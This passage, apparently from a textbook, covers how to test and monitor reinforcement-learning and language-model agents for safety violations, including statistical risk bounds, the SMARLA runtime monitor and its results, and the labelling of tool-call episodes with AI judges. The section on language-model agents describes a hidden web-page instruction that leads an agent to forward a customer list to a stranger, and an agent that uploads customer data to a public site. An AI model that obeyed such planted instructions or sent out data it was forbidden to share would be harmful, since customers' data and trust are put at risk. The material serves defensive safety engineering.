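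A test that fails an agent for any violation can reject an agent whose risk is below the limit. If the limit is 1 percent per episode and the agent's true risk is 0.1 percent, it still has a 32 percent chance of at least one violation in 390 episodes. A violation therefore proves that the agent can fail, but not that its risk exceeds the limit. Testers who want to allow occasional violations need more episodes. With one violation in n episodes, the 95 percent upper bound on the risk is about 4.7/n, so supporting a limit of 1 percent takes roughly 470 episodes.

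The 3/n bound also assumes independent episodes. If neither the agent nor the environment behaves randomly, a thousand runs from the same starting state produce the same episode, so they count as one test. To get independent tests, the tester has to draw new starting states at random. The tests also have to be new to the agent, because if engineers retrain it until it passes a fixed set of 1,000 tests, passing them is weak evidence about how it behaves in other situations.

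Even with independent episodes, the bound applies only to the conditions of the test. If the delivery robot completes 1,000 deliveries on a dry ramp, its risk on a dry ramp is probably below 0.003. This result doesn't bound its risk on a wet ramp. A tester also can't apply the bound to tests that a search has chosen, because those cases are less common in ordinary use than in the tests. If a search tries the hardest cases and finds no unsafe episodes, that is encouraging, but it doesn't give a number for the risk.

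A low bound on the risk of an unsafe episode can still allow many violations if people use the agent often. If the risk is 0.003 per delivery, a company that makes 100,000 deliveries a day would have about 300 unsafe ones daily. Testing can't rule out such violations, so engineers also try to catch them as they develop.

### Predicting a violation during a run

SMARLA, the monitor by Zolfagharian and colleagues, runs alongside the agent and raises an alarm when the current episode looks likely to become unsafe. It uses the same kind of abstract states and random forest as STARLA:

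1. The engineers run the trained agent from different starting states and label each episode as safe or unsafe.
2. They replace each state with its abstract state, and describe each episode by a row of ones and zeros that shows which abstract states it contains.
3. They train a random forest to predict the label from this row.
4. During a new episode, the monitor updates the row after every step, and the forest estimates the probability of a violation.
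5. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of a confidence interval around this estimate reaches 50 percent.

The interval depends on how much the trees disagree. If the forest has m trees, with an average estimate of p and a standard deviation of σ, the interval is

p ± 1.96 · σ / √m

For example, with 100 trees, an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.53. A monitor that uses the upper end raises an alarm, even though the estimate itself is below 0.5. Using the upper end gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. In Cart-Pole, it caused 11 false alarms in 1,000 episodes, while using the estimate itself caused two. Using the lower end caused none, but the alarm came at step 57 on average instead of step 41.

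The upper end of the interval is better understood as a way to make the monitor more cautious. The researchers interpret the interval as a range that contains the true probability with 95 percent certainty, which is too strong because the trees all learn from the same episodes. Adding trees narrows the interval without adding any knowledge about the danger. With 10,000 trees, the interval in the example would run from 0.44 to 0.46, and the monitor would not raise an alarm.

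The researchers trained a monitor for each of their three environments and tested it on 1,000 new episodes.

| | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 2,200 | 2,200 | 4,000 |
| Unsafe training episodes | 215 | 279 | 222 |
| Abstract states | 1,659 | 13,171 | 136 |
| Unsafe test episodes | 99 | 132 | 59 |
| Violations predicted | 99 | 132 | 40 |
| False alarms | 11 | 2 | 46 |
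| Average step of the alarm | 41 | 21 | 4 |
| Average number of steps left | 104 | 74 | 3 |
| Smallest number of steps left | 67 | 57 | 1 |

In Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car, the monitor predicted every violation long before it happened. The Cart-Pole test included 99 violations, so by the rule of three, the monitor's true miss rate there could still be as high as 3 percent.

The results for Highway are much weaker. The monitor missed 19 of 59 collisions, and 46 of its 86 alarms were false. The paper reports a precision of about 96 percent for this task, but that figure is an average weighted by the number of safe and unsafe episodes, and 94 percent of the episodes were safe. Precision for the alarms alone was below 50 percent, which matters more to someone who has to respond to them. The researchers also tried recording how often each abstract state occurred, not just whether it occurred. This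 made predictions late in the episode more accurate but increased the number of false alarms to 67.

The long warning times in the other two tasks are partly due to how simple the tasks are. The agent's policy is deterministic, and He and colleagues, who use the same two environments, assume that the dynamics are too. If so, the starting state determines whether the episode will be unsafe, and a perfect monitor could raise the alarm before the first step. SMARLA's probability then reflects incomplete information about an outcome that is already fixed. On a real road, other drivers haven't yet decided what they will do, so no monitor could predict every collision so early.

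An early alarm is also useful only if there is still time to prevent the violation. In these tests, the researchers let every episode run to its end to check the prediction, instead of handing control to a backup policy. In one Mountain-Car example, the car gains so much speed going down the right-hand slope that it can't stop before the left border. An alarm raised after the car can no longer stop in time would be correct but useless. To find out whether the warnings come early enough, researchers would have to intervene at each alarm and count the violations that still occur.

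The monitor also depends on how well the agent's Q-values reflect danger. In all three environments, they reflect at least some of it, because a violation ends the episode or brings a penalty. The delivery robot, however, loses nothing by entering the restricted room. Suppose the building also had an ordinary corridor where every action was worth 9.5, as in the restricted room. The robot's Q-values would be identical in the two places, so SMARLA would put them in the same abstract state, however small the intervals were, and could not distinguish the permitted route from the forbidden one. A program that checked the robot's position could distinguish them.

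When the agent enters an abstract state that never appeared in the training data, the monitor can either stop the agent or ignore the state. Zolfagharian and colleagues ignored new states, which worked because their test episodes contained only a few. But an unfamiliar danger is likely to produce new states, so stopping or slowing down may be better for a real vehicle when it is safe to do so.

SMARLA needs only a few milliseconds per prediction, so it could run on a small robot. For now, it works only with agents that use Q-values and choose from a fixed list of actions. Highway, the most complex of the three tasks, has a state of just 15 numbers. Engineers would also have to retrain the monitor whenever they retrained the agent, because the Q-values would change.

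### Language-model agents

The same definitions apply to agents that run on language models. A person gives the agent a task in ordinary words, such as sending every customer an invoice, and the agent calls tools that search files, run programs or send messages. Each tool call is an action, and the whole task is an episode. The state includes the conversation so far and everything the tools can read or change. The episode ends when the agent reports that it has finished, gives up or reaches a limit on tool calls.

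Such an agent can succeed at its task in an unsafe episode, like the delivery robot that drives through the restricted room. For example, an agent that must not send customer data outside the company might upload the customer list to a public website to convert it into the right format, and then send every invoice correctly.

For these agents, it helps to distinguish the first warning sign, the boundary crossing and the harm. Suppose the agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to forward the customer list to a stranger. The first warning sign is that the agent opens the list, which its task doesn't require. It crosses the boundary when it sends the list to an outside address. The harm occurs when somebody uses the list to defraud customers, perhaps weeks later.

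| What happens | Warning sign | Boundary crossed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the list but doesn't send it | yes | no | no |
| The agent sends the list, but nobody reads the message | yes | yes | no |
| The agent sends the list, and the recipient defrauds customers | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent needs the list for its task and sends it to the wrong person, who deletes it | no | yes | no |

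If testers count only harm, they will call the second and fourth episodes safe, although the agent broke the requirement and avoided harm only by luck. They may also miss the third if they stop watching when the task ends. If they count every warning sign as a violation, they will call the first episode unsafe, although the agent did nothing forbidden. For measuring risk, counting boundary crossings is usually best, because they correspond to the requirement and appear in the record of tool calls. Warning signs are more useful for a monitor, which has to act before the agent crosses the boundary.

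Unlike a monitor for a car, a monitor for tool calls can hold back a call while a program or a person checks it, and the agent waits. This doesn't help if an earlier call has already started something nobody can stop, such as a bank transfer, which is the equivalent of the delivery robot's slide.

Checking each call separately can miss violations that involve several calls. The agent may be allowed to read the customer list and to send messages to outsiders, but not to read the list and then pass it on. This rule applies to a sequence of actions, as does the rule that the hospital robot must disinfect before it enters the ward. An automaton can record whether the agent has read the list, but blocking every later message to outsiders would also block harmless ones, so the monitor has to examine what the messages contain. Developers of language-model agents now monitor sequences of actions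 as well as single ones.

Labelling the episodes is also harder than in Cart-Pole, where a script only has to compare the cart's position with 2.4. A script can check whether a message went to an outside address, but deciding whether the message revealed something confidential may require judgement, and people can't read every record. Testers can use another language model as an automatic judge, but they need to compare its labels with people's labels on a sample of tasks.

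When violations are rare, how often a judge agrees with human reviewers is a poor measure of its accuracy. If reviewers find 20 unsafe episodes among 1,000, a judge that labels every episode safe will agree with them 98 percent of the time but miss all 20. It is more informative to measure separately how many unsafe episodes the judge catches and how many safe ones it wrongly flags.

With these two rates, testers can also correct a biased count. Suppose the judge catches 90 percent of unsafe episodes and wrongly flags 2 percent of safe ones. If the true risk is 0.02, it flags

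0.9 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0376

of all episodes, almost twice the true share. Working backwards from the flagged share gives the right answer:

(0.0376 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 0.02

This works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new tasks as on the sample that people checked, and if those people's labels are correct.

Missed violations also make a test with no flags weaker evidence of safety. If the judge catches a fraction c of unsafe episodes and flags none in n tasks, the upper bound on the risk is 3/(c · n) instead of 3/n. For example, if the judge misses half of all unsafe episodes, 1,000 tasks without a flag give an upper bound of 0.006 instead of 0.003.
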